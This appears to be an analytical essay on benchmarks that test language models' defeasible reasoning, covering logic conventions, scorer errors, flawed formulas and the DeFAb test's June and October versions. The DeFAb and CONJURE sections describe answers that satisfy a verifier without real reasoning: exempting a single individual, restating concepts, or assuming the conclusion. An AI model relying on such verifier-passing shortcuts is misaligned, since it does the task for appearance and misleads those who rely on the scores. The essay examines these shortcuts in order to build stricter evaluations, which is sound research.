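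Human judgement does not clearly favour either logic. Antoniou and colleagues cite a 1987 paper in which David Touretzky, John Horty and Richmond Thomason found a "clash of intuitions" even in a simple language for inheritance with exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count the basic Nixon diamond among their 15 uncontroversial patterns, but not an extended diamond in which Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active. Sadhu and colleagues did not compare DeReLab's answers with people's. A model's answer about a conflict may therefore differ from that of one of these programs and still match many people's.

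### Which argument wins

Tools that use the same semantics can still differ in which arguments they allow to attack each other. Suppose that black-and-white birds are normally penguins, that penguins never fly, and that birds nesting high in trees normally fly. Tweety is a black-and-white bird that nests high in a tree. In ASPIC+, which ArgGYM uses, the penguin argument defeats the nest argument and can't be attacked in return, because the penguin argument's conclusion comes from a strict rule. The answer is therefore that Tweety doesn't fly.

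ASPIC−, which Bowers and colleagues use in ABDA-NL, allows the nest argument to attack in return, so the question stays undecided. That seems more reasonable, because the evidence that Tweety is a penguin is itself only a default. Bowers and colleagues cite an experiment that found this kind of rebuttal closer to how people evaluate arguments. Adding the reverse rule, that nothing that flies is a penguin, to an ASPIC+ theory would give the same result, but ArgGYM does not add such rules automatically.

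The choice between the last-link and weakest-link principles can also reverse an answer. Suppose the defaults have these strengths, with 3 the strongest:

- Tweety has a penguin's silhouette, so it is normally a penguin (1).
- Penguins normally don't fly (3).
- Tweety is in a treetop, so it normally flies (2).

Last-link compares the final defaults, 3 and 2, and concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. Weakest-link compares 1 and 2 and concludes that it does.

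If the numbers stand for reliability, weakest-link gives the better answer, since a reliable rule about penguins is little help when we can barely tell whether Tweety is a penguin. Last-link makes more sense when the numbers stand for authority. Suppose an official guideline (1) classes scooters as vehicles, a statute (3) bans vehicles from parks, and a local by-law (2) lets residents ride scooters there. A court that accepts the guideline's classification would apply the statute over the by-law, however little authority the guideline has. In ArgGYM, the rules have random names and the strengths stand for nothing, so neither principle is more appropriate, and a model only has to follow the one in the prompt.

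Even the term "weakest-link" covers more than one method. Suppose one argument uses defaults of strength 1 and 4, another uses defaults of strength 2 and 3, and both start from facts. Under the *elitist* version, an argument is weaker if one of its defaults is weaker than every default in the other, so the argument with 1 and 4 loses. Under the *democratic* version, an argument is weaker if each of its defaults is weaker than some default in the other. The argument with 2 and 3 then loses because both are weaker than 4, even though the other argument contains the weakest default. ArgGYM includes problems that use each version, while ABDA-NL always uses the democratic one.

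Logics also differ on whether several rules can jointly defeat the rules that oppose them. Suppose experts A and B say that a bird flies, and C and D say that it doesn't. A outranks C, B outranks D, and there is no other ranking between the two sides. With *team defeat*, it follows that the bird flies, because each opponent is outranked by A or B. Without team defeat, that conclusion doesn't follow, because no single expert outranks both opponents.

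### Whether a defeated claim is false

Tests also differ in what an exception establishes. In DeReLab, the correct answer is "yes" if the program finds the hypothesis entailed, "no" if defeated and "unknown" if undetermined. In DeFAb, an exception can block a prediction without proving its opposite.

The difference does not matter if the new fact is a direct denial, such as "Mip is not green". But in conversations about defaults, DeReLab's generator picks at random between direct denials and statements that an object is an exception to a rule. "Mip is an exception to the rule that kitylus are green" could mean that Mip breaks the rule and so is not green, or that the rule doesn't apply to Mip, which leaves its colour open, as a defeater in Nute's logic does. DeReLab's answer of "no" fits only the first meaning.

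A similar problem may affect the chains of defaults. Suppose kitylus are generally metal and metal objects are generally shiny, and we learn that Mip the kitylu is not metal. We no longer have a reason to think Mip is shiny, but we have no reason to think it isn't, so "unknown" seems the best answer. DeReLab's generator puts exceptions on intermediate properties like this one. Sadhu and colleagues say the expected answer changes from "yes" to "no" after a defeating fact, which suggests the program would mark "unknown" wrong.

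This could change how we interpret GPT-5.1's very low score after defeating facts were introduced. The model often changed its answer during these conversations, and some of its wrong answers may have been "unknown". Counting the "unknown" answers separately would show how much of the failure came from not revising the original answer and how much came from a different interpretation of what an exception establishes.

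Such differences may also matter in training. After Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on ArgGYM, its scores rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR, but fell by 2.0 points on LogicBench's 440 non-monotonic yes-or-no questions. The largest falls were 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and 6.3 on reasoning about priorities. Learning ArgGYM's conventions may have made the model worse at questions that assume different ones. But the 2.0-point fall amounts to only about nine questions, so it could also be chance.

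### Checking the program

Once the logic is fixed, a good way to check the software is to compare its answers with those of a program that someone else wrote. ArgGYM computes its answers with PyArg, and Deveci and colleagues repeated the calculations with Arg2P, a separate implementation of ASPIC+. Their 11,400 comparisons covered every theory in the dataset and the versions of those theories after updates and reference solutions. The two programs agreed on the status of every claim under grounded semantics and on all 600 answers to questions about other semantics.

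The two programs differed in one convention. PyArg treats rules with the same content as one rule, even if their names differ, while Arg2P keeps them separate. Suppose a theory contains the default "birds fly" twice, as r1 and r2, and an exception blocks r1. PyArg would block both copies, but in Arg2P r2 would still support the conclusion that Tweety flies. This difference changed the intermediate arguments in 380 theories but did not change any final status.

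A model's answer can also introduce a duplicate rule, so Deveci and colleagues screened 17,640 answers from 21 earlier runs and rescored the 625 at risk. Three verdicts changed, all from failure to success, and no model's overall score moved by more than 0.1 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that ArgGYM's software applies its chosen logic, ASPIC+, correctly, but since both programs implement ASPIC+, it is not evidence that the logic's conventions, such as the ban on rebutting strict conclusions, are right.

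Two solvers for defeasible logic can also give different answers when rules form a loop. Suppose birds normally fly, tame birds normally don't fly, tame birds normally have keepers, and birds with keepers are normally tame. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we would expect it to fly, because nothing suggests that it is tame. To conclude this, the solver must first show that it can't prove Tweety is tame. That requires showing that it can't prove Tweety has a keeper, which in turn requires showing that it can't prove Tweety is tame. Under the version of defeasible logic that Antoniou and colleagues take as standard, this never ends, so the solver cannot conclude that Tweety flies. Under an alternative called the well-founded semantics, circular support counts as no support, so the solver can conclude that Tweety flies.

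The code that reads and scores answers can also contain errors. Cooper and colleagues say that their results for exceptions use a "well-formedness-fixed" scorer, which implies that an earlier version misjudged whether some answers had a permitted form. SLR-Bench's grader apparently rejected lists of trains that its published formula would have accepted. Comparing two solvers would not have revealed either problem, because neither was in the logic.

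### From English to formulas

A solver can also give a wrong answer because its formulas do not match the English. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas. FOLIO contains short stories, each with conclusions that a model must label true, false or unknown. MALLS contains single sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. The team checked 100 MALLS entries from a part that the dataset's creators had described as human-checked.

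| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% |
| – with a syntax error | 10.5% | 3% |
| – with the wrong meaning | 32.0% | 39% |
| Ambiguous English | 17.8% | 51% |

The FOLIO figure overstates how often single sentences are wrong. Of the 275 entries, 73 are whole stories of about six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if one of its sentences is bad. If each wrong entry contained one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong.

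Some of the errors are serious. One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes both. From the fact that a vacation at home was relaxing, a solver would conclude that the scenery was beautiful. In one FOLIO story, the formula misspells "bonnie" as "bonne", so a solver would treat the two spellings as different people.

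FOLIO's labels were more accurate than its formulas. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%). When they used the Z3 solver to compute labels from the original formulas, about 36 of the results (18%) differed from the published labels. Even if all 17 wrong labels were among these, the published label was right and the computed one wrong in more than half of them.

Such errors also distort comparisons between models. When Brunello and colleagues asked models to translate FOLIO's sentences into formulas, Gemma 4 31B scored 50.9% against the original formulas and GPT-4o-mini scored 48.4%. Against the corrected formulas, they scored 74.2% and 61.5%, so the gap grew from 2.5 to 12.7 points. Better marking may not explain all of the improvement, because the models also received a corrected list of symbols to use.

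The two checkers could also make mistakes. Before discussing their differences, they disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries. But high error rates are avoidable, since they found no wrong formulas in 213 entries from a third collection, made up of logic exercises that an automatic tool had checked.

FOLIO and MALLS test deduction and translation. Most program-scored tests of non-deductive reasoning instead generate the formulas first and then turn them into English. This makes wrong formulas less likely, but the English can still be ambiguous. Brunello and colleagues found recurring ambiguities in "some", "either … or" and "if", which can mean "if and only if". "Unless" is also ambiguous. Here are four ways to read "Birds fly unless they are penguins", with the answers they give to "Does Tweety fly?"

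| Reading | We know only that Tweety is a bird | We know that Tweety is a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird that is not a penguin flies | Unknown | Unknown |
| A bird flies if and only if it is not a penguin | Unknown | No |
| Birds fly by default, but the default doesn't apply to penguins | Yes | Unknown |
| Birds fly by default, but penguins don't fly | Yes | No |

Each reading gives a different pair of answers, so a program that uses one reading will reject some sensible answers based on the others.

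"Usually" can mean "in most cases" instead of stating a default. Suppose 90 of a school's 100 pupils live in the nearest town, and 600 of the town's 1,000 residents are over 40. Then the pupils usually live in the town, and the town's residents are usually over 40. If a test treats both statements as defaults, the solver will chain them and conclude that a given pupil is over 40. A model that reads "usually" as "in most cases" would be right to reject this conclusion, but the program would mark its answer wrong.

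DeReLab's sentences sometimes leave out such words. In its chains of properties, objects "generally" have a property, but the template for a default in its class hierarchies has no such qualifier. A model could reasonably read such a default as having no exceptions and then treat a later exception as a contradiction.

The wording of the question also matters. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tried several phrasings for one of their patterns, such as "can we reasonably infer" and "is it reasonable to conclude". Some changes barely affected the models' answers (a correlation of 0.99), but for one phrasing the correlation was −0.05, so the two sets of answers were essentially unrelated.

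People can catch some of these problems by checking the translations. ABDA-NL uses a language model to turn a user's English into a rule, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two attempts may produce different rules. The tool therefore shows the user each proposed rule as both a sentence and a formula, and adds it only if the user approves. For larger datasets, Brunello and colleagues had a language model propose corrections and flag doubtful entries for people to review. With this help, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about 20% of its entries, compared with the more than 76% they would have had to review without it.

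### True in the theory, false in the world

If the theory contains a false statement, a perfect translation and a perfect solver will still give false answers. Cooper and colleagues draw DeFAb's facts from the Gene Ontology, which is curated by experts but can still contain mistakes and gaps. They give no error rate for these facts and list the lack of an additional independent check by domain experts as a limitation.

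The defaults built from the database may be less reliable than the facts. In a planned extension of the test, a default ordinarily has to fit only 25% of the relevant cases in the database, or 50% in a stricter subset. Few people would say that something "normally" happens if it happens a quarter of the time. The true share could be higher, though, because the database leaves out functions that nobody has studied.

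An exception can also pass the verifier without explaining any biology. Cooper and colleagues give the example of intrinsically disordered proteins, whose discovery overturned the assumption that a protein needs a fixed three-dimensional shape to function. A verifier could accept the rule that these proteins are exceptions, whatever the reason they function without a fixed shape. It would accept the rule even if the original observation had been a laboratory error, because it takes the observation as given. Cooper and colleagues write that an accepted edit "may still misrepresent biology".

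Tests with invented words, such as "kitylus", avoid false facts because the words refer to nothing real. But they give little evidence of how a model would handle real knowledge that is incomplete or partly wrong.

The best defence of program-scored tests is that their answers are meant to be correct only relative to a stated theory. Similarly, a maths problem about two trains can have a correct answer even though the trains don't exist, and a judge can correctly apply a law that they think is unwise. Reasoning accurately from premises one has not checked, or even believes to be false, is a useful skill. Anyone with the theory and the software can also recompute the answer. Cooper and colleagues claim only this kind of correctness and say that scores on their dataset are not evidence of clinical validity.

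This defence works only if the model receives the same theory as the solver, including the conventions of its logic. ArgGYM comes close, because its prompts give the preference principle whenever it could affect the answer. FOLIO's faulty entries fail this standard, because the sentence the model reads and the formula the solver uses have different meanings. In DeReLab, the words "is an exception" do not by themselves determine whether a model should answer "no" or "unknown".

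The defence also doesn't cover claims about reasoning outside the theory. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models share a human bias against unwelcome evidence. That conclusion holds only if an unbiased person would also give the "no" that DeReLab's program computes.

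## DeFAb: how a second version changed the meaning of a test

DeFAb appeared in June 2026, and a very different version followed in October. In the June version, the tested models did badly, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that the models "do not reliably internalize defeasible reasoning". In the October version, two newer models solved every task. A simple program that never looks for a general exception also solved every task, which led Cooper and colleagues to propose a stricter test.

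### Restoring a fact, a rule or an exception

DeFAb uses a version of the defeasible logic described earlier. To make a task, a program removes one element from a theory and asks the model to repair the damage. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a small theory about bears:

```
facts      the grizzly, the black bear and the polar bear are bears
           the polar bear lives in the Arctic and hunts seals
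strict     bear                      →  mammal
default    bear                      ⇒  hibernates
exception  bear, arctic, hunts-seals ⇝  not-hibernates
```

- *Level 1* removes a fact. Without "the grizzly is a bear", the theory no longer predicts that the grizzly hibernates, and the model has to restore that prediction.
- *Level 2* removes a rule, such as the default that bears hibernate.
- *Level 3* removes the exception. The theory then predicts that the polar bear hibernates. The model learns that this is wrong and has to supply an exception.

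Let T be the theory after the removal, h the model's answer, q the prediction at issue and E(T) everything that follows from T. At Levels 1 and 2, q is missing from E(T), and the October version accepts any permitted answer that brings it back:

q ∉ E(T)  and  q ∈ E(T + h).

At Level 3, q is present, and the rule is the one given in the first section, that q has to go while every other prediction stays:

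q ∉ E(T + h)  and  E(T) \ {q} ⊆ E(T + h).

"Arctic bears are an exception" passes because it removes only the theory's prediction that the polar bear hibernates. "All bears are an exception" fails because it also removes the predictions that the grizzly and the black bear hibernate.

Under the Level 3 rule, a task is usable only if no other prediction depends on q. Suppose the theory also had the default that hibernating animals lose weight in winter. Withdrawing "the polar bear hibernates" would then also remove "the polar bear loses weight", so no exception could pass.

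The June version scored answers more narrowly. An answer counted as fully correct only if it matched a reference answer, and each of the main exception tasks had only one reference answer. An exception that was otherwise correct but lacked a priority over the default scored 0.75 out of 1, although a defeater can block a default without a priority.

At Level 2, the model chose from six candidate rules. In the bear example, Cooper and colleagues give "mammals hibernate" as a wrong option because it is too broad. But every mammal in this theory is a bear, so that option has the same consequences as the missing rule. The October rule would accept "mammals hibernate" if the task permitted that answer.

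### A perfect solver and weaker models

The main June evaluation tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 on 374 tasks about missing rules and 35 about missing exceptions, in biology, law and materials science. The best model solved 65% of the exception tasks, averaged over two ways of prompting. A rule-based solver got every task right, in under 50 microseconds each.

The solver's score is weak evidence of how hard the tasks are, because the solver runs the same algorithm that produced the labels. The score shows that the program's results are consistent and that every task has an answer. The solver also received the theory as formulas, while the models had to read a prompt and write an answer that another program could decode. Deveci and colleagues describe DeFAb's verifier as exact, but an independent check would need a second solver, like the one they used for ArgGYM.

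The average of 65% also obscures how much scores depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 solved 92.9% of the exception tasks. Such prompts raised the Level 3 scores of three of the four models, typically by 56 to 79 percentage points, but lowered Claude's Level 3 score and every model's Level 2 score.

Cooper and colleagues also gave the models each task in four wordings, from narrative English to pure Prolog, and reported a score that counted only the worst of the four results. On missing rules, this score ranged from 7.8% to 23.5%. Random guessing among six candidates would get 16.7%, so at least one model did worse than chance. They present the 23.5% as a drop from 65%, but the 65% is for exceptions, not missing rules.

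### Most of the failures were unreadable answers

A model can score below chance if the program cannot read its answers. Cooper and colleagues classified about 61,000 responses, and their counts give the following percentages.

| Wording of the task | Unreadable | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative English | 82.6% | 15.8% | 91.3% |
| Logic notation with English labels | 28.8% | 64.8% | 90.9% |
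| Prolog with comments in English | 24.8% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Prolog only | 29.1% | 65.0% | 92.2% |

The wording greatly changed how many answers the program could read, but barely changed the share of those answers that were right. The readable answers may have come from easier tasks, and the counts pool all models, prompts and levels. Still, there is no sign in them that models reasoned worse about stories than about formulas.

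The program caused much of the problem. To score an answer in narrative English, it had to turn the sentence back into a formula. Cooper and colleagues tested this step on 50 of their own reference answers from each subject. The program recovered the right formula for 34% in biology, 12% in materials science and none in law, so a model that gave exactly the expected sentence would usually have failed. Its average recovery rate across the three subjects was about 15%, close to the models' 15.8%.

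Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this loss and call the worst-wording scores conservative, which is too generous, because a score that mostly reflects how poorly the program handles English cannot support a conclusion about defeasible reasoning. In a separate trial with 190 missing-rule tasks from other databases, all in Prolog, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every task and the other two models solved 94.7%.

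The required answer format also affected how much of a model's ability the test revealed. When Cooper and colleagues imposed a fixed output format, Kimi-K2.5's score rose from 27.6% to 60.0%, but 97.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were unreadable.

Some failures on exception tasks are harder to classify. DeFAb-Hard, a set of 235 more difficult exception tasks, includes problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, long chains of rules or several wrong predictions at once. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 53.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.5%. Given a theory that wrongly predicted that Opus flies, Claude answered "Opus is a bird". The program could parse this answer, but it supports the wrong prediction instead of giving an exception to it. Claude made the same kind of mistake on every DeFAb-Hard task when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

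With reasoning, Claude correctly traced how the theory reached the bad prediction. But on the tasks with unfamiliar vocabulary, 94% of its responses didn't end with an exception the program could extract. Its score therefore reflects both a misreading of the question and a failure to finish the answer properly.

DeepSeek-R1's results are better evidence of a real difficulty. With written reasoning, it solved 98.9% of the tasks with long chains but only 59.0% of those with two or three wrong predictions. A model can state an exception in the right format and still fail to find one that deals with several wrong predictions at once.

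### Replacing familiar words with invented ones

A model may know from its training that polar bears don't hibernate, and may have seen the exact rule that a task removed. To test for this, Cooper and colleagues built versions of the June tasks with invented words in place of the real ones. Models scored an average of 13.6 points higher with the real words. In a matched comparison on exception tasks, the gap was 19.4 points.

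With only 35 exception tasks, a gap of 19.4 points amounts to about seven tasks. A score near 50% on 35 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points. Testing several models on the same tasks does not add tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The gap's cause is uncertain too. Cooper and colleagues treat it as a measure of contamination, meaning that the material was in the models' training data. But familiar words could help even with a new task. Someone who knows that polar bears hunt through the winter has a reason to look at the Arctic and the seals first, while an invented word like "xekijef" gives no such hint. Invented words may also be harder to copy correctly into an answer. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also have memorised the structure of a task, which changing the words would not reveal.

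### In October, two models solved everything

The October version takes all its tasks from the Gene Ontology, whereas the June release drew on 18 sources. Only 123 of its 225,507 tasks require an exception as the answer. Cooper and colleagues tested six newer models on 150 tasks with a missing fact, 150 with a missing rule and 36 that require an exception. They presented each task in two prompt styles, direct and structured, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens.

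| Model | Solved, direct (of 336) | Solved, structured (of 336) | Broke the answer rules | Hit the length limit | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 | 111 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 273 | 38 | 336 | 0 | 25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 205 | 99 | 2 | 366 | 0 |

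The scores of 65% in June and 100% in October are not directly comparable, because the data, models, prompts and rule for accepting an answer all changed. The June score also covered only exceptions, which make up just 36 of the 336 October tasks, so a model that failed all 36 could still have scored 89% in October. One could measure how much the models had improved by running the June models on the October tasks.

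The other four models failed 1,054 times, but only 36 of those failures were readable, permitted answers that missed the target. The rest may have little to do with reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the clearest example. It solved every task in the structured style but only 133 in the direct style, and all 203 of its failures broke the answer rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the opposite, solving 273 tasks in the direct style and only 38 in the structured style.

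Some of the rule-breaking answers may still contain mistakes in reasoning. For instance, "Opus is a bird" is not a permitted answer to a task that asks for an exception. Kimi-K2.6's answers that hit the limit could have been right or wrong if completed. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Cooper and colleagues took one answer per prompt and did not give every model the same reasoning settings.

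None of the permitted answers to the exception tasks removed a prediction that should have stayed. There was an easy way to avoid such removals, so this result may not show careful revision.

### An exception for one individual

In the bear example, a model could answer: "If the polar bear is a bear, don't conclude that the polar bear hibernates." This withdraws the bad prediction and cannot affect the other bears. It passes the October rule without identifying what makes polar bears different.

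Cooper and colleagues found that a generic repair of this kind, which names only the observed entity, solved all 336 tasks, as did a simple symbolic search. The theories make the shortcut easy because each of the release's 3,144,222 rule conditions is a single fact about an entity, so an answer about one named entity fits the form of the rules around it. The renaming check from the train puzzles would expose such an answer.

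This 100% is more informative than the solver's 100% in June because it shows that a model can pass every task without choosing how far an exception should reach, which is the ability DeFAb was meant to test. The scores do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol took the shortcut or looked for something more general.

The verifier does catch many exceptions that block more than the bad prediction. Cooper and colleagues tried a circular exception that blocks a whole group of predictions whenever the theory makes them. It removed the bad prediction in all 36 exception tasks but also removed others in 34, and the verifier rejected those 34 answers. In the remaining two tasks, there were no other predictions for it to remove.

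The June release had included a mathematical test, CONJURE, with extra checks against empty answers. Each problem removes a condition from a known theorem, making the theorem false, and the model must invent a new condition that makes it provable again. In a trial, Claude Opus 4.7 had one attempt at each of 26 problems, and the proof checker Lean accepted eight of its answers. The extra checks showed that seven of the eight merely restated an existing concept and the eighth assumed the theorem's conclusion. Without those checks, the reported success rate would have been 31% instead of zero.

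### A stricter rule for three birds

Under the rule that Cooper and colleagues propose for DeFAb, an exception must also cover other cases like the observed one. Suppose Tweety and Pip are penguins and Robin is a sparrow. The theory predicts that all three fly, but we learn that Tweety doesn't. The task-maker decides that the exception should cover both penguins but not the sparrow.

Let W be the set of predictions that should disappear, here "Tweety flies" and "Pip flies". A permitted exception passes if the predictions it removes are exactly those in W:

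E(T) \ E(T + h) = W.

If W contained only "Tweety flies", this would be the same as the October rule. The two rules give different verdicts on two of these three exceptions:

| Exception | Predictions removed | October rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety | Tweety flies | Accept | Reject |
| Penguins | Tweety flies, Pip flies | Reject | Accept |
| All birds | All three | Reject | Reject |

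The October rule accepts an exception for Tweety alone but rejects one for penguins, because "Pip flies" is one of the other predictions that must survive. A general exception can pass only where it removes no prediction besides the one the observation contradicts. A model trained with this rule as a reward could therefore learn to prefer exceptions for single individuals.

The planned tasks use biological groups. For example, the Gene Ontology might record that a protein helps build a cell wall. A default might narrow this to a plant cell wall, and the model would have to find that the default should not apply to fungi. The model is given all the entities and the public evidence about them, but not the list of predictions to remove.

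This hidden list brings back the problem that one observation doesn't determine how far an exception should reach. Cooper and colleagues plan to use only tasks where a symbolic search can work out the intended scope from the public evidence. The evidence would then be sufficient for their search, but a model with different assumptions might still reach another sensible answer.

Any permitted condition that separates the right cases will count as correct. If the penguins in a task happened to be the same individuals as the zoo birds, and both conditions were permitted, either would pass. A rule can therefore fit all the cases in a task but fail elsewhere, as many of the formulas in *ABD* did. The planned tasks have at most 12 entities each, so Cooper and colleagues intend to vary the entities and test models on families of problems absent from training.

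Guessing is another risk, because an exception may have only one condition and the prompt lists the permitted symbols. For example, one simple baseline always picks the widest suitable group, and another always picks the narrowest. Cooper and colleagues will keep the tasks that these baselines solve, so a model's score will mean little unless it is clearly higher than the baselines' scores.

They also plan two training and feedback studies with Qwen2.5 models. One will compare training on exceptions the verifier accepted with training on exceptions it rejected. The other will let a model revise its first answer, with or without being told what that answer changed in the theory. When the October version came out, the new tasks were unfinished and none of these results were available. The training study will go ahead only if the untrained models give readable but wrong answers at least 5% of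 the time. On the released tasks, the six October models did so in fewer than 1% of responses.

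## Whether success shows reasoning or pattern matching

If a model solves every problem on one of these tests, some readers will conclude that it can reason, and others that it has only learned what right answers tend to look like. Both conclusions depend on premises that the evidence only partly supports.

### The argument for reasoning

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generator made new problems, so the model cannot have recalled the answers.
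2. The verifier is exact, so it did not let wrong answers through.
3. No simpler method would have passed.
4. Therefore, the model reasoned.

Testing a model on new problems rules out only the recall of particular answers, such as the answer to one problem about Mip the kitylu. The model could still have memorised a template, for example that the answer in this generator's problems becomes "no" when a sentence with "not" appears. Such a template may work on new problems just as well as a general rule that the model could use on any content, such as the rule that a default gives way when an exception applies.

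DeReLab uses invented words, which prevent a model from answering by recalling facts. Sadhu and colleagues argue that correct answers can therefore only come from reasoning over the stated premises, but a model could also use the form of the sentences. DeReLab checks for this separately by including some new facts that sound negative but change nothing, because an earlier fact has already defeated the conclusion. A model that goes by the wording will say that these facts weaken the conclusion.

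### What training on a generator teaches

ArgGYM's training experiment gives some idea of how far learning from one generator generalizes. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on fresh problems, using the verifier's verdicts as the reward, and tested it on 1,440 other problems. The training problems covered 82 combinations of task and level, all within the first 12 of ArgGYM's 15 levels. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

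| Test problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Combinations used in training | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Other combinations from levels 1–12 | 15.5 | 45.2 |
| Levels 13–15 | 6.2 | 38.4 |

None of the test problems appeared in training, so memorised answers cannot explain these gains. The model also improved on levels more complex than any it was trained on. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 9.9% to 0.8%, which explains part of the improvement, but the drop is too small to explain most of it.

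It is less clear what the model learned, because most of the gain came from tasks that require changing a theory. Any working change passes, so a single recipe may solve many problems. To overturn the claim that Tweety flies, a model could always add a default for the opposite conclusion and enough preferences for it to take priority, without working out the status of every other claim. The model improved much less on the analysis tasks, which usually have one right answer. Still, a recipe that works on theories of any size is a general method, and we would hardly say that a person using it was only matching patterns.

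If the model had become better at reasoning about exceptions in general, it should also have improved on other tests of defeasible inference. The changes there were small:

- BoardgameQA and LogicNMR both started above 92%, and training removed about 15% and 24% of the remaining errors. In BoardgameQA's main set, three-step problems improved by 4.4 points, while one-step problems got 1.2 points worse.
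- δ-NLI rose from 82.4% to 84.4%, partly because more answers were readable. On the questions that both versions of the model answered readably, the rise was from 84.5% to 85.6%.
- DEFREASING and Belief-R did not change, though both left plenty of room for improvement. On Belief-R, the model still almost never revised a conclusion.

The learned skill therefore carried over mainly to tests that, like ArgGYM, state their rules, exceptions and priorities explicitly. This result comes from one training run on one small model, and a larger model might transfer more of the skill.

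### Whether the tests share one ability

Deveci and colleagues also compared how several tests rank the same 12 untrained configurations. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the configurations in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

| Test | Rank correlation with ArgGYM | Range of scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| δ-NLI | 0.82 | 76.2–90.3 |
| LogicNMR | 0.70 | 34.7–98.9 |
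| LogicBench | 0.52 | 81.7–85.5 |
| BoardgameQA | 0.46 | 73.2–96.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 0.17 | 68.6–77.6 |
| DEFREASING | −0.38 | 69.9–83.0 |

With only 12 configurations, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.59, positive or negative, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the correlations for δ-NLI and LogicNMR are that strong. The LogicBench scores are also so close that small random differences could reorder the models.

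The correlation of 0.82 is interesting because the two tests look so different, with ArgGYM using symbols and a solver and δ-NLI using everyday English and human opinion. But larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation may reflect general capability rather than a specific ability to handle exceptions.

The training experiment is evidence against a single ability determining scores on both ArgGYM and δ-NLI. After training, Qwen3.5-4B did better on ArgGYM than any of the 12 untrained configurations, the best of which scored 39.3%. If one ability determined both scores, the trained model should also have been near the top on δ-NLI, but it scored 84.4%, well below Qwen3.5-27B's 90.3%. The two models answered somewhat different sets of δ-NLI questions, however.

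The ranking of models on DEFREASING may depend mostly on how each model interprets one type of question. Most of Qwen3.5-4B's errors there came from that type. A model that failed it completely and answered everything else correctly would score 69%, close to what several of the stronger models got. The negative correlation with DEFREASING therefore does not show that skill at one test harms performance on the other.

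### What exact grading leaves open

A verifier can apply its acceptance rule correctly and still pass an answer that contains no general rule. SLR-Bench's published formula, for example, accepts a list of trains. A verifier also checks only the final answer. Ma and colleagues give an example in which [1, 2] becomes [2, 4], [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], and the model has to transform [5, 6]. The model could get [10, 12] by doubling every number, by doubling the first number and then the second, or by using a complicated polynomial that happens to fit.

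To tell such methods apart, Ma and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning behind each correct answer and classify the answer as surface fitting, an inferior rule (one that is too complicated or too specific) or true generalisation. They checked a sample of its classifications against human ones, but the method still relies on the kind of judgement that program scoring was meant to replace. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, as Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

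The premise that no simpler method would pass is the hardest to establish, because test-makers can try only the methods they think of. They found a simpler one in DeFAb, where exempting the observed individual solved all 336 tasks. Held-out worlds exposed another in ABD, where many formulas fitted the given worlds but failed on new ones. Where nobody has found a shortcut, each serious attempt that fails makes the premise more plausible but does not prove it.

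### The argument for pattern matching

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. Reasoning depends on a problem's logical form and not on its subject.
2. Changing the names or the wording leaves the logical form alone.
3. Models' scores fall after such changes.
4. Therefore, models match patterns instead of reasoning.

*Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores fall, using ContextHub, a set of deductive and abductive problems. A program generates logical templates, such as "(A or B) → C". Each template appears once with bare letters and again as short texts that a language model writes about subjects such as health, religion or technology. The answer to each problem is "true", "false" or "N/A".

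The table gives scores on deduction at two of the four levels of difficulty. For the worded versions, it gives the lowest and highest scores among nine subjects. Each score is F1 averaged over the three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33.

| Model | Level 2, letters | Level 2, words | Level 4, letters | Level 4, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 63–75 | 83.5 | 40–53 |
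| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.0 | 66–82 | 76.9 | 45–54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 66–77 | 45.1 | 44–55 |

Using words instead of letters lowered the two large models' scores by a wide margin but raised the small model's score at level 2. Reliance on familiar content might explain the small model's results, and also why models scored higher with real names than with invented ones in DeFAb. It does not explain why GPT-4o did best with bare letters, which offer no familiar content.

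GPT-4o could evidently do much of the logic, so its difficulty with words may lie in translating the text into logic. Ambiguous English may also explain some of the difference, since a model that reads "if" as "if and only if" could answer "false" where the answer key has "N/A". Carelessly written texts explain little of it, because human checkers found that at least 96% of the sampled texts at each level matched their templates.

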